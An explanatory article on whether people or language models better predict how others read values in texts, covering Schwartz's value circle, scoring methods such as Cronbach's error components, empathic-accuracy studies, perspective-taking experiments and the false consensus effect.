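# Can AI Predict How Other People Read Values Better Than People Can?

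## What does it mean to predict how someone else reads a value?

People who read the same sentence often disagree about which values it expresses. Psychologists have studied how well one person can judge another since the 1930s, and researchers now test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on a similar task. For *Whose Values?* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked Americans to rate the values expressed in posts from the social network X. One post, reworded for anonymity, was "Not all disabilities are visible!" Everyone who rated it saw a strong concern for the equality and protection of all people and agreed that it does not express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some read the post as a strong reminder to be humble when drawing conclusions about strangers, while others saw much less humility in it.

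A value reading is one person's judgment of which values a text, act or proposal expresses, or of what a value word such as "equality" requires in a given case. The target is the person or group whose reading someone tries to predict. A prediction is accurate to the extent that it matches the target's own answer. If the target sees little humility in a post, for example, that answer remains the standard even when an expert disagrees.

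Some raters left comments that give clues about why they disagree. One saw a post about an approaching solar storm as an act of care, because the writer was passing on useful news. Another thought of the northern lights and the beauty of the earth, and marked humility and love of nature. In a post about an American football player thanking a fourth-grade teacher, one rater saw dependability and care, and another saw a story about success. These raters seem to disagree more about which part of the post matters than about what the value words mean.

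### The values, and what it is to read one

The raters worked from a list of 19 values. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) treats basic values as broad goals that guide a person's life across situations and matter more to some people than to others. It arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones far apart. Freedom of thought, freedom of action and stimulation make up openness to change. Pleasure lies between this group and self-enhancement, which covers achievement, power over people and power through resources. Next comes face, which means protecting one's public image, and then the conservation values: personal security, the security of society, tradition, obeying rules and not upsetting others. Humility lies between these and self-transcendence, which covers dependability and care towards one's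 own circle, concern for all people, protection of nature and tolerance.

Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested the matching questionnaire on 53,472 people. It measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and the values fell around the circle in the predicted order. This is good evidence that the list describes what people in many places care about, but not that two people will find the same value in the same post. For example, Schwartz and colleagues define humility as recognizing one's own insignificance in the larger scheme of things. A rater who applies that definition strictly may find little humility in a post about hidden disabilities, while a rater who has the everyday meaning in mind may find a lot.

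Holding a value differs from reading one in what someone else writes, and researchers measure the two differently. Schwartz and colleagues measure the values people hold by describing a person with certain goals and asking respondents how similar that person is to them. Epstein and colleagues ask to what extent a post reflects a value, which someone can answer without sharing the value. For example, an atheist can see that a Christmas greeting expresses tradition. Still, for 8 of the 19 values, how strongly raters held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post.

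Reading a value in a post is also different from taking a position on the issue. When Epstein and colleagues had a language model rate posts, they told it that a post can reflect a value by supporting or opposing it. Under those instructions, a rant against speed limits reflects obedience to rules, and two people can agree on this reading while disagreeing about speed limits. Two people who support the same disability bill can also read it differently, one as justice for everyone and the other as looking after one's own.

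*Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier surveys in which people in Turkey valued equality as much as other Europeans did but endorsed gender equality less. In Turkey, the two attitudes even had a slightly negative correlation. In the paper's first study, 630 participants in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom listed situations in which a given value mattered, and the behaviors that came to mind differed between countries and also a good deal within them. In a second study, 677 participants could match behaviors to the right value even when only participants from another country had thought of them. So people will probably agree more when asked whether an act fits a value than when asked what they see in a situation, and a predictor's score will depend on which question the target had to answer.

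### Asking a language model

Engineers train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then train it to follow instructions. If someone gives it a post, the 19 definitions and a scale from 0 to 6, it will return 19 ratings, which are the model's own reading of the post. To predict somebody else's reading, the user has to add information about the target. A model that predicts or voices how a given person or group would read something is called a perspective model.

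Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared two ways of adding that information. The first prompted the model to answer as a member of a group, such as Democrats. The second also included the group's answers to the five most similar questions. They collected predictions in three ways: from the probabilities the model assigned to each answer option as its next word, from a run of 30 simulated answers, and from percentages the model output directly.

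The choice of method mattered a great deal. In one check, a model was told the exact bias of a coin and asked to simulate a flip. Its next-word probabilities were far from the stated bias, while the other two methods came much closer. On real opinion questions, GPT-4's stated percentages misplaced about 23% of a group's answers, its simulated answers 28%, and its next-word probabilities 55%. Spreading the guesses evenly over all the options would have misplaced 36%. These models are now old, but GPT-4 did better or worse than an even spread depending on the method, which is a reason to be wary of any claim that "the model" can or cannot predict a group.

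### One person, an average, or a spread

Predicting how someone else reads a value can mean predicting at least three things: how one particular person reads the post, how a group reads it on average, and how readings vary within the group. The invented ratings below, for humility in a single post, show how a prediction can be accurate on one of these and far off on another.

| | Actual rating | Predictor A | Predictor B | Predictor C |
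|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Carla | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Dev | 6 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Group average | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average miss per person | | 2.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Distance between spreads | | 2.5 | 0 | 1 |

All three predictors get the group average exactly right and every individual wrong. Predictor A describes a lukewarm reader, but no one in the group is lukewarm. Predictor B gets the spread exactly right, with two low ratings and two high ones, but assigns them to the wrong people. Only Predictor C would help someone who is about to talk to Carla.

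Real data contain such cases. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) ran a competition on predicting disagreement, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, with separate contests for predicting a named rater's label and the spread of labels. For one item, four raters judged on a scale from −5 to 5 whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" ask the same thing. They answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average is 1.25, and no rater's answer was within two points of it.

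A model that is good at one of these tasks may not be good at another. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on economic games and personality questionnaires. Neither involves reading values, but both pose the same problem. Centaur-70B, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, ranked second at matching the spread of human behavior but eighteenth at predicting individuals. Claude Opus 5 ranked first at predicting individuals, but its predictions varied only about half as much as people's actual responses.

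### Keeping score

The simplest score is absolute error, the size of the gap between prediction and report, averaged over cases. The "average miss" in the table is an example. Spreads are often scored with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the predicted ratings would have to move along the scale, on average, to match the real set, regardless of who gave which rating.

Rank correlation compares the order of two people's ratings and ignores their size. Epstein and colleagues use it to test whether the values one person rated highest in a post, out of 19, are also the ones another person rated highest. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Two people can therefore agree even if one gives higher ratings overall. But the measure can mislead when a post expresses few values. Suppose two people each give a 1 to a single value and 0 to the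 other eighteen, but choose different values. They agree on 17 of 19 ratings, and their absolute difference averages about 0.1 on a seven-point scale, but their rank correlation is about −0.05. If both give only zeros, the correlation is undefined, and the researchers had to drop such pairs even though the two people agreed perfectly. They therefore use the correlations to compare predictors with one another, and also report absolute error. However, a predictor that always answers zero will have a low absolute error on any value that people rarely see.

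Human answers are also noisy, and no predictor should have to match the noise. Huang and colleagues resampled the human responses to estimate how close a perfect predictor of the spread could come. On average, the best model on each task was 4.6 times as far off as the estimate for a perfect predictor.

### Insight into a person, or knowledge of people

A predictor can have a low error for reasons other than skill. The book chapter *Accuracy* gives the example of a man who correctly forecasts a warm, sunny day. He may have used the best meteorological tools, or he may be an optimist who usually predicts nice weather. The psychologist Cronbach worked out what this means for judging people in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (1954), a technical report that preceded his better-known 1955 article.

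Suppose a judge predicts the ratings of many people on many items. Write $y_{oi}$ for the predicted rating of person $o$ on item $i$, $x_{oi}$ for the real one, and bars for averages. Every error then splits into four parts:

$$y_{oi}-x_{oi}=(\bar y-\bar x)+[(\bar y_o-\bar y)-(\bar x_o-\bar x)]+[(\bar y_i-\bar y)-(\bar x_i-\bar x)]+(y'_{oi}-x'_{oi})$$

- *Elevation*, $(\bar y-\bar x)$, is the amount by which the judge's numbers run too high or too low overall.
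- *Differential elevation*, the bracket with the $o$ averages, is the error about which people give high ratings in general.
- *Stereotype accuracy*, the bracket with the $i$ averages, is the error about which items get high ratings from people in general.
- *Differential accuracy*, the term with the primes, is the error that remains about this person on this item, once both sets of averages are out of the way.

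Averaged over all people and items, the squared error is the sum of the four squared parts. A judge can therefore look perceptive by using the right region of the scale and knowing which items are popular, without knowing how Ana differs from Ben. Cronbach tried the method on eight job candidates who had interviewed one another and then guessed each other's answers to a short questionnaire. Their guesses about which items would score high correlated with the truth at 0.74 on average, but their guesses about which people would score high generally correlated weakly. Cronbach himself said that a sample of eight people proves little.

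Knowledge of the norm is also easy to teach. Cronbach cites a study by Lorge and Diamond in which judges estimated how many people would pass various test items. The best judges' estimates correlated at 0.73 with the real difficulties and the poorest judges' at 0.56. After the researchers told them the difficulty of a few items, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.73.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) makes a similar separation for models. For each society, it subtracts the constant amount by which a model was too high or too low, then reports the remaining error over 150 scenarios. This is close to removing Cronbach's elevation.

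If a judge has the average right, the mean squared error is $\sigma_y^2+\sigma_x^2-2r\sigma_x\sigma_y$, where $\sigma_y$ is the spread of the guesses, $\sigma_x$ the real spread and $r$ the correlation between guesses and truth. The error is smallest when $\sigma_y=r\sigma_x$, so imperfect guesses should vary less than the real values. Suppose IQ scores have a standard deviation of 16 and a teacher's guesses correlate at 0.4 with them. If the guesses are spread as widely as the real scores, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 17.5 points. Guessing the class average for every pupil lowers it to 16, and narrowing the spread of the guesses to 6.4 points lowers it to 14.7. Guesses based on weak but real information can therefore be less accurate than giving everyone the average, if they are spread too widely. For the same reason, the narrow spread Huang and colleagues found in models' predictions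 is not necessarily a defect. Some narrowing makes guesses about individuals more accurate, but it misleads anyone who uses those guesses to judge how much the group varies.

### The simple rivals

Some very simple methods predict well, so an error score means little until it is compared with theirs. The simplest is projection, which means using one's own view as evidence of what others think. It works when people agree. Anyone who saw concern for all people in the disability post could have predicted the other raters' answers by assuming they saw it too. Projection fails on the invented humility ratings, where each of the four readers would miss the other three by 3.3 to 4 points on average, compared with 2.5 for Predictor A, which guesses 3 for everyone. Projection can also lead people to overestimate how common their own reading is, an error known as false consensus.

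Another baseline is to always guess the most common answer. Leonardelli and colleagues included this "most frequent" baseline in their competition. When Huang and colleagues gave models only a person's demographics and one personality question, the best model picked the right answer 32.4% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the most common answer would have been right.

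A guesser who knows the target's group can give that group's typical answer. Cronbach reports evidence from the psychologist N. L. Gage that judges predicted a stranger better when they described the typical member of the stranger's group than when they tried to describe the individual. The group's typical answer is therefore a hard baseline for both people and models to beat. A model can also rely too heavily on the group. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) checks for this by calculating what share of the variation in answers a demographic trait accounts for, once among real people and once among the model's simulated ones. A larger share in the simulation means that the model is stereotyping. The benchmark also scores the model and the simple baselines on the same people, which makes the comparison fair.

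Which baseline is hardest to beat depends on whether one is predicting each person's answer or the distribution of answers across the group. Suppose 60% of a group choose one answer and the rest split 20%, 10% and 10% over three others. Guessing the majority answer for everyone is right for 60% of individuals, while spreading guesses evenly over the four options is right for only 25%. But the even spread is slightly closer to the group's distribution, because it misplaces 35% of the answers and the majority guess misplaces 40%.

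## How accurately do people infer what others think?

The psychologist William Ickes popularized the term "empathic accuracy" for how closely an inference about someone's thoughts or feelings matches what that person reports. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* (Hodges, Kezer and colleagues, 2024) describes the method he and his colleagues developed to measure it. Researchers film a person, called the target, having a conversation or answering questions. The target then watches the recording, which stops at set intervals or at moments the target picks. At each stop, the target reports what he or she was thinking and feeling. Other people, called perceivers, watch the same recording with the same stops and guess what the target was thinking and feeling. Independent coders compare each guess with the target's report and rate the match on a three- or four-point scale. A perceiver can be an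 outsider or the other person in the conversation, in which case both people can guess about each other.

Suppose a man says on film that he would gladly pay more tax for schools, and later reports that he was thinking "I hope she doesn't ask what I earn." A perceiver who guesses that he felt awkward about money would get credit, while one who guesses that he was thinking about children would get little or none, even though that is a sensible reading of what he said. The target's own report is the standard for accuracy, as it is for value readings.

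In a rival method, the target watches the recording and moves a slider to show how good or bad he or she felt from moment to moment. Perceivers then use the slider to show how they think the target felt. This method doesn't measure what the target was thinking about. Hodges and colleagues know of one study in which people took both tests, and the two scores were uncorrelated. Whether someone seems "good at reading people" therefore depends a lot on the test.

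In *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, Hodges and Kezer (2021) describe human performance on Ickes's test as better than chance but not very accurate. Perceivers do better with targets who say aloud what they are thinking, so a group of perceivers can look skilled because it had easy targets. A comparison between people and a model is therefore fair only if both judge the same targets.

### Which cues help

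People infer what others think more accurately from their words than from their faces and posture. Hodges and Kezer describe two experiments that removed some of the cues. In the first, perceivers who only heard the targets did about as well as those who also saw them. Both groups did better than a third, which saw the video with the speech filtered until the words were unintelligible. In 2007 Hall and Schmid Mast found the same pattern and added a group that read a transcript. The readers did worse than the listeners but better than people who had only the picture. So a language model that gets only text misses something in the voice, but it still has the words, which are the most useful cue.

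Knowing about the group a person belongs to also helps. Hodges and Kezer filmed interviews with nine men who had grown up in the Middle East and asked 326 White American students to guess the men's thoughts. Students whose guesses were more stereotypical were more accurate, perhaps because the stereotypes were less negative than the researchers had assumed. The researchers had expected these students to do worse because they thought the stereotypes would be negative and wrong. Students also did better when their guesses stayed close to what the man was saying at that moment. In an earlier study of new mothers, perceivers who guessed typical thoughts, such as being short of sleep or loving the baby, were also more accurate. Part of these perceivers' accuracy may be what Cronbach called stereotype accuracy.

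### Putting yourself in someone's shoes

Perspective-taking means imagining another person's point of view without new information from that person. Most people expect it to help them infer what others think. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether it does. The researchers also described one of eight tests to each of 336 people and asked whether participants told to adopt the other person's perspective would do better than participants not told to. About 68% said they would, 16% expected them to do worse, and 16% expected no difference.

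The first 15 experiments used standard tests with strangers as targets. Participants named the emotion in photographs of faces, bodies or just the eyes, told real smiles from fake ones in short videos, or judged whether people were lying about topics such as their happiest childhood memory. The perspective-takers reported trying harder to see things from the target's point of view, and they took longer, but their accuracy was 0.26 standard deviations lower on average. They were significantly less accurate in three of the 16 comparisons and significantly more accurate in one, with no clear difference in the other 12.

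A photograph of a stranger may give the imagination nothing to work with, so the next nine experiments used romantic partners, or strangers who had just had a short conversation. Participants predicted how much the other person would like certain activities, films, jokes, videos or works of art, or how far the other person would agree with a list of opinions. In one experiment, business students acted out a performance review and then guessed what the other person had thought of it. Perspective-takers' predictions missed by slightly more than other participants' did, by about 0.16 standard deviations. The two groups did not differ reliably in how well their predictions correlated with the answers or in how many predictions were exactly right. Across all 25 experiments, perspective-takers were less accurate by 0.23 standard deviations.

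The average loss in accuracy is small, and most of the individual experiments do not show it, so the results do not establish that perspective-taking does harm. But they make it unlikely that perspective-taking produces the gain most people in the survey expected. Participants who were not told to take the other person's perspective were still guessing what that person thought, so they must have been considering the person already. Eyal and colleagues point out that a reminder might still help a politician who would otherwise forget about the citizens affected by a policy. The reminder would bring the politician's existing beliefs about those citizens to mind without making those beliefs more accurate.

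### Less egocentric, but no more accurate

The perspective-taking instruction did make people less egocentric on one task. In a story, Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves, and her sister moves it to a red one. Participants say how likely Vicki is to look first in each container. They know the violin is in the red one, and this tends to influence their answers. Participants given the instruction gave the red container a lower probability, which is an improvement because Vicki cannot know about the move.

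In that story, a guess that moves away from one's own knowledge also moves towards the right answer. This may not be true of guesses about opinions and value readings. Egocentrism is how close a prediction is to the predictor's own view, and accuracy is how close it is to the target's. Suppose you rate the humility in a post at 5 on a scale from 0 to 6, and your friend rates it at 4. If you assume your friend agrees with you, you miss by 1. If you try to imagine your friend's view and settle on 2, your guess is less egocentric but misses by 2. If your friend's rating were 1, the same change would reduce the miss from 4 to 1.

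Eyal and colleagues found that when people predicted their partner's opinions, perspective-taking made the predictions less egocentric but not reliably more accurate. Without instructions, the predictions correlated at 0.57 with the predictor's own opinions. Perspective-taking lowered this to 0.37, but the correlation with the partner's actual answers barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.46. The number of predictions that were exactly right rose from 4.9 to 6.0 out of 21, but in a repeat with new couples, perspective-takers got fewer exactly right than the others, 4.0 against 4.6. In seven experiments, the researchers also told some participants to assume that the other person saw everything exactly as they did. This made the predictions much more egocentric but not reliably less accurate. People seem to have replaced their own view with guesses that were no more accurate. For married couples,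 such guesses may even be less accurate, since spouses in an older study by Hoch would have predicted each other better by giving their own opinions as their predictions.

If a study of political opponents only asks about issues on which Republicans and Democrats disagree, anything that pushes people's guesses away from their own views will raise accuracy, even if they have no insight into the other side. A better test also includes issues on which the two sides agree, and checks whether people can tell these from the issues on which they disagree.

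### People we know well

People predict someone's opinions more accurately when they know the person. In one of the experiments by Eyal and colleagues, couples met another couple, and participants predicted how strongly their partner or one of the strangers would agree with 21 statements, such as "I would like to spend a year in London or Paris." Without special instructions, predictions correlated with the real answers at 0.33 for partners and 0.07 for strangers. Participants got 4.6 answers exactly right for partners and 3.4 for strangers, while picking at random on the seven-point scale would get 3 right on average. Couples were much better at predicting which activities the other liked, such as playing tennis or doing the dishes, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.68 in two experiments. Perhaps this is because partners can see each other do these activities, while many opinions never come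 up.

On values in particular, Ginosar Yaari, Katsoty and colleagues (2024), in *Wishful Perceiving*, ran six studies with 2,225 people. Perceivers reported their own values and described the values, behavior or traits of someone close to them, and that person gave a self-report on the same questions. Since people who are close often do share values, a perceiver who says "she cares about tradition, like me" may simply be right. The researchers therefore checked whether the perceiver's own values still predicted the description once they had accounted for the target's self-report. In simplified form:

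$$\text{perceived value}=a+b\cdot\text{target's report}+c\cdot\text{perceiver's own value}$$

$b$ is above zero if perceivers track the target, and $c$ is above zero if they also project their own values onto the target. The researchers found projection for both values and behavior, and for spouses, romantic partners, children, parents and friends. They also found some evidence that it is stronger in better relationships. Closeness may therefore bring both more information about a person and more projection.

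People who know a friend imperfectly, and know that friends tend to be alike, should rely somewhat on their own values when inferring the friend's, so a positive $c$ does not prove that they are making a mistake. Whether they rely on their own values too much depends on how alike the pairs really are. Hanel (2018), in *The perception of family city and country values is often biased*, found in four studies across three countries that people also misjudge the values of groups they belong to, even though they presumably have plenty of experience with their own family and city.

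These studies concern the values people hold. No participant had to predict which values a partner would see in a post, and knowing what a partner cares about would only partly reveal that.

### Angry posts and people who disagree

Studies of political posts come closer to value reading, because people in them judge a short text by a stranger. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2023) compared how outraged people felt when they wrote tweets with how outraged they seemed to readers. *People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets* (Dolan, 2023) gives details of the three field studies. The researchers collected tweets on contentious topics, such as Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and messaged the writers shortly after they posted to ask what they had felt while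 writing. Politically partisan observers then each rated 30 tweets. Across 333 writers and 650 observers, the observers saw more outrage than the writers reported. They did not overestimate happiness in the same way.

The gap was wider for observers who spent more time on social media to learn about politics. In follow-up experiments, Brady and colleagues showed people simulated feeds with more of the tweets whose outrage readers tend to overestimate. These participants concluded that the network as a whole was more outraged, and that its members were more extreme and disliked the other side more.

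Some authors may have written more angrily than they felt, so an observer could read the text correctly and still be wrong about the author. Brady told Dolan that this probably does not explain the whole effect, but that the study was not designed to separate exaggeration by authors from misreading by observers. Whatever the cause, the errors tend to run in one direction, so averaging many observers' guesses would not remove them. Genzer (2025) reports that outside social media, people also rate others' emotions, especially negative ones, as more intense than the people feeling them do.

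People are also worse at predicting those who disagree with them, and they hardly seem to notice. Payne, Bird and Catmur (2025), in *Feedback on Mental State Inferences Improves Accuracy and Awareness*, showed 142 Americans one of a real person's survey answers, such as strong disagreement that their own gender is superior. Participants then predicted that person's answer to a related question on a five-point scale. They were exactly right 44% of the time when the person's first answer was close to their own and 38% of the time when it was not, yet their confidence was almost the same, at 73 and 71 out of 100. Confidence also tracked accuracy less well when the person disagreed with them, though more confident guesses were still somewhat more likely to be right. Payne and Catmur (2024), in *People are overconfident in their ability to predict the beliefs*, had described an earlier study of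 256 people in which greater confidence about people who disagreed with them went with more errors, but the newer data did not show this.

These figures need careful reading for two reasons. First, a confidence of 73 on a scale that ends at "extremely confident" does not mean that someone expects to be right 73% of the time, so one cannot simply subtract accuracy from it. Second, Payne and colleagues chose targets who had given the most common answers in the survey. Someone who knew those answers could have scored close to 100%, so the low scores show that participants did not know what most people think, and are weaker evidence of how well they understand individuals. Because of this choice, participants also met a target who disagreed with them only on questions where their own view was less common.

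Feedback improved participants' guesses only about the person it concerned. When Payne and colleagues told participants the right answers for eight targets, they became less confident about other targets but no more accurate. In a second experiment, 90 people learned whether each of their guesses was right and could then revise it. They improved more than they would have by ruling out the wrong answer and picking another at random. However, the researchers excluded trials in which participants kept an answer they knew was wrong, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it was.

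### Asking

In their last experiment, Eyal and colleagues tested an alternative they call perspective-getting, which means learning another person's view by asking and listening. They recruited 104 couples who had been together for an average of ten years. One partner in each couple predicted the other's answers to 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors got no special instructions. Others spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. The rest spent five minutes asking their partner about all the statements, or only the even-numbered or odd-numbered ones. The partners answered in words, so the predictors still had to infer the ratings.

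| What the predictor did first | Correlation with partner's answers | Average miss | Exact hits out of 20 | Exact hits the predictor expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.50 | 1.46 | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 0.39 | 1.71 | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about the even half | 0.65 | 1.15 | 7.43 | 14.45 |
| Asked about the odd half | 0.66 | 1.21 | 6.35 | 13.53 |
| Asked about everything | 0.81 | 0.88 | 8.60 | 14.80 |

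Unsurprisingly, people predicted an answer better after hearing it, but they hardly noticed the improvement, which gives them little reason to ask. Predictors in every group expected to get far more answers exactly right than they did, and those who had asked about everything were not markedly more confident than those who had only imagined the answers.

Predictors who asked about half of the statements improved only on that half. The statements come from a set designed to be unrelated to one another, so an answer about one gives few clues about the others. A conversation might help more widely if the statements were related. Each group had only about 20 couples. Couples who discussed every statement ended up with more similar opinions than couples without instructions, so some predictors may have shifted towards their partner's view while listening.

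Which people an AI should be compared with depends on what the model knows about the target. A model given only someone's age, sex and party is in roughly the position of a stranger, and beating strangers may not be hard. A model that has seen many of a person's earlier answers should be compared with someone who knows that person well. Telling the human predictors to imagine themselves in the target's position would not make them harder to beat. The hardest to beat would be someone who has spent five minutes asking the target about the matter, although a model with access to the same conversation should get the same advantage. Even after hearing their partner's view on every statement, predictors picked the wrong number on the scale more than half the time. Some of those errors probably came from converting a spoken opinion into a point on the scale, which a model would also have to do.

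## When is it a mistake to assume that others think as you do?

When people can't ask others what they think, they tend to start from their own view. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The “False Consensus Effect”*, asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent." Students could refuse and still get credit for taking part. Each student decided in private and then estimated what percentage of students would agree. The average estimate was 62.2% among the 48 who agreed and 33.0% among the 32 who refused.

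The true figure was 60%, so the students who agreed were close and those who refused guessed 27 points too low. With the "Eat at Joe's" board, 70% agreed, and even those who agreed guessed only 60.8%. Ross and colleagues define the effect as people who make a choice thinking it is more common than people who make the opposite choice do. People can therefore show the effect without overestimating how common their own choice is, and even while knowing that most people would choose differently. In one of their questionnaire studies, 34% of students said they would not let a supermarket use their filmed remarks in a commercial. These students expected 43% of their peers to refuse, while those who would have allowed it expected 24%.

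The students in the sandwich-board study also rated the personalities of two people, one said to have agreed to wear the board and the other to have refused. Students who had refused drew stronger conclusions about the person who agreed (139.7 on an index of eight traits) than about the one who refused (106.8). Students who had agreed made little distinction between the two (120.1 and 125.3). Someone who thinks almost everyone would refuse has reason to find a person who agrees peculiar, so misjudging how common a choice is can lead to misjudging the people who make it.

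Many studies have found the same pattern since. *False Consensus Effect* (Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári) describes a 1985 meta-analysis that pooled 115 tests and found a moderate effect. It also describes a 2024 study of lobbyists, journalists and other unelected political elites, whose beliefs about public opinion leaned towards their own views.

### Your own answer is evidence

A gap between two groups' estimates does not prove that anyone has reasoned badly. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made this objection in 1989 and later explained it with a bag of red and blue chips in *A message from psychologists to economists* (Dawes, 1999). One person draws a blue chip, another draws a red one, and neither sees the other's chip. The first person should expect more blue chips in the bag than the second does. If they could learn nothing from one chip, they could learn nothing from the next, and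 even 100,000 chips would be useless. A person's own answer is also a sample of one, and Dawes asks why it should be weaker evidence about Stanford students than the previous participant's answer.

How much one answer should count depends on what the person knew before. Suppose you know nothing about the support for a proposal, so every share $p$ from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. If you support it yourself, each possible $p$ becomes more plausible in proportion to its size, and your best estimate is

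$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\cdot p\,dp}{\int_0^1 p\,dp}=\frac{1/3}{1/2}=\frac{2}{3}$$

By the same reasoning, an opponent should expect one third. If you then learn that $k$ out of $n$ randomly chosen other people support the proposal, the best estimates are

$$\text{supporter: }\frac{k+2}{n+3}\qquad\text{opponent: }\frac{k+1}{n+3}$$

The supporter knows of one more supporter than the opponent does, so the justified gap between their estimates is $1/(n+3)$. It shrinks quickly as they learn about other people:

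| What both have learned about others | Supporter's estimate | Opponent's estimate | Justified gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 33% | 33 points |
| 1 person, who supports it | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| 3 people, who all support it | 83% | 67% | 17 points |
| 20 people, who all support it | 96% | 91% | 4 points |

The gap in the sandwich-board study was 29 points, slightly less than would be justified if the students knew nothing about their peers. But they presumably knew something. If they knew as much as they would have learned from the answers of ten randomly chosen peers, a gap of only about 8 points was justified. The study did not measure what they knew, so it cannot show whether they relied too heavily on their own choice.

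The gap is also justified only while people don't know each other's answers. If a supporter and an opponent who know nothing else tell each other their views, both then know of one supporter and one opponent, and both should estimate 50% support.

Vanberg (2019), in *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*, applies the argument to beliefs about beliefs. Two tourists each choose between two unfamiliar foods. The first likes the look of food A and can reasonably expect the second to choose it too, and also to predict that the first will choose it. However, the evidence for the second expectation is weaker. Suppose 70% of people prefer one of the foods, but nobody knows which. In Vanberg's model, the first tourist should then see a 58% chance that the second makes the same choice, but should expect the second to give the first's choice a probability of only 51% on average.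 So people with good reason to think that others share their reading of a text have much less reason to think that others know how they read it.

### More than the evidence allows

Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, tested whether people give up their first estimate when they learn about others. They described the sandwich-board study to 222 students and asked how many participants had agreed to wear the board. The students then imagined hearing from one participant, then from three and finally from 20, all of whom had agreed. At the start, students who would have worn the board themselves gave estimates 19.8 points higher than those who would not. After 20 unanimous answers, the gap was still 14.9 points, with average estimates of 66.7% and 51.8%. The formula above gives 96% and 91%. (Krueger and Clement count slightly differently and put the justified gap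 at 4.55 points.)

Both groups' larger mistake was to give the 20 other people so little weight. If only 51.8% of students were willing, the chance of 20 agreeing in a row would be about two in a million. Perhaps the students did not treat an imagined run of 20 as a random sample. Another 97 students did a similar task with chips from an urn and came closer to the correct answer, estimating that 83.6% of the chips were blue after 20 blue chips. But after the first blue chip, three quarters of them kept their estimate at 50%, when they should have raised it to 67%. If people ignore a single chip but not their own single answer, they are probably not doing the calculation that Dawes describes, even when their estimates fit it.

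Another experiment compared how much people rely on their own answer and on one other person's when they estimate how many people agree with a statement. The statement was "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly." Some of the 97 students agreed with it and learned that a randomly chosen student disagreed, while others disagreed and learned that a randomly chosen student agreed. Both groups knew of one person who agreed and one who disagreed, so they should have given the same estimate. But those who agreed estimated that 58.9% of people would agree, and those who disagreed estimated 47.2%. Overall, the students' own answers made a difference of 21 points to their estimates, and the other student's answer made a difference of 9.5 points.

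The students expected other people to project, but didn't correct for it in themselves. They thought someone who agreed with the statement would estimate 66% agreement and someone who disagreed would estimate 48%, a gap close to the one in their own estimates.

Whether people project too much is easier to judge from many questions than from one. Suppose 60% of people support a proposal. A supporter who follows the formula and says 67% is 7 points too high, and an opponent who says 33% is 27 points too low. Both err towards their own view, although both have reasoned well. Over many questions, such errors should cancel out, because people hold popular views more often than unpopular ones. If someone's estimates still lean towards their own answers, they are giving those answers too much weight.

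Krueger and Clement call this the truly false consensus effect. They measure it by correlating each person's answers with the errors in their estimates. Across 40 personality statements, such as "I like poetry," the correlation averaged 0.16 for 122 students. Bunker and Varnum (2021), in *How strong is the association between social media use and false consensus?*, found an average of 0.30 for personality traits among 456 students. Heavier social media users showed a stronger effect, but the correlations were weak, between 0.10 and 0.17 for traits, political attitudes and motives. Dawes accepts that it is an error to give your own answer more weight than another person's, and objects only to the older definition.

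Krueger and Clement warned some students about the bias, showed others the true percentage after each estimate, and did both for a third group. None of this reduced projection, although seeing the true percentages made the estimates less extreme and lowered the average error from about 22 points to about 19. The students projected too much, but they would not have done better by ignoring their own views. Their estimates correlated with the true percentages at only 0.07, and this fell to 0.01 once the researchers statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers, so nearly all of the little accuracy they had came from projecting.

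### When projection pays

Projection works when the other person is likely to agree with you and you have no better information. Suppose 70% of people support a proposal, and everyone assumes that a randomly chosen person agrees with them. Supporters are right 70% of the time and opponents 30%, so the overall success rate is $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=58\%$. If everyone instead guessed that the person supports the proposal, they would be right 70% of the time. The whole improvement comes from opponents, since supporters make the same guess either way. But people can only guess the majority view if they know what it is, and someone who doesn't know is still better off projecting than tossing a coin.

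Now suppose that people predict the view of their partner, who agrees with them 80% of the time. Projection is right 80% of the time, while guessing the majority view is still right only 70% of the time. Even opponents of the proposal are more accurate if they project. If both partners support it in 60% of couples, both oppose it in 20%, and the remaining 20% are split, two-thirds of opponents have a partner who also opposes it.

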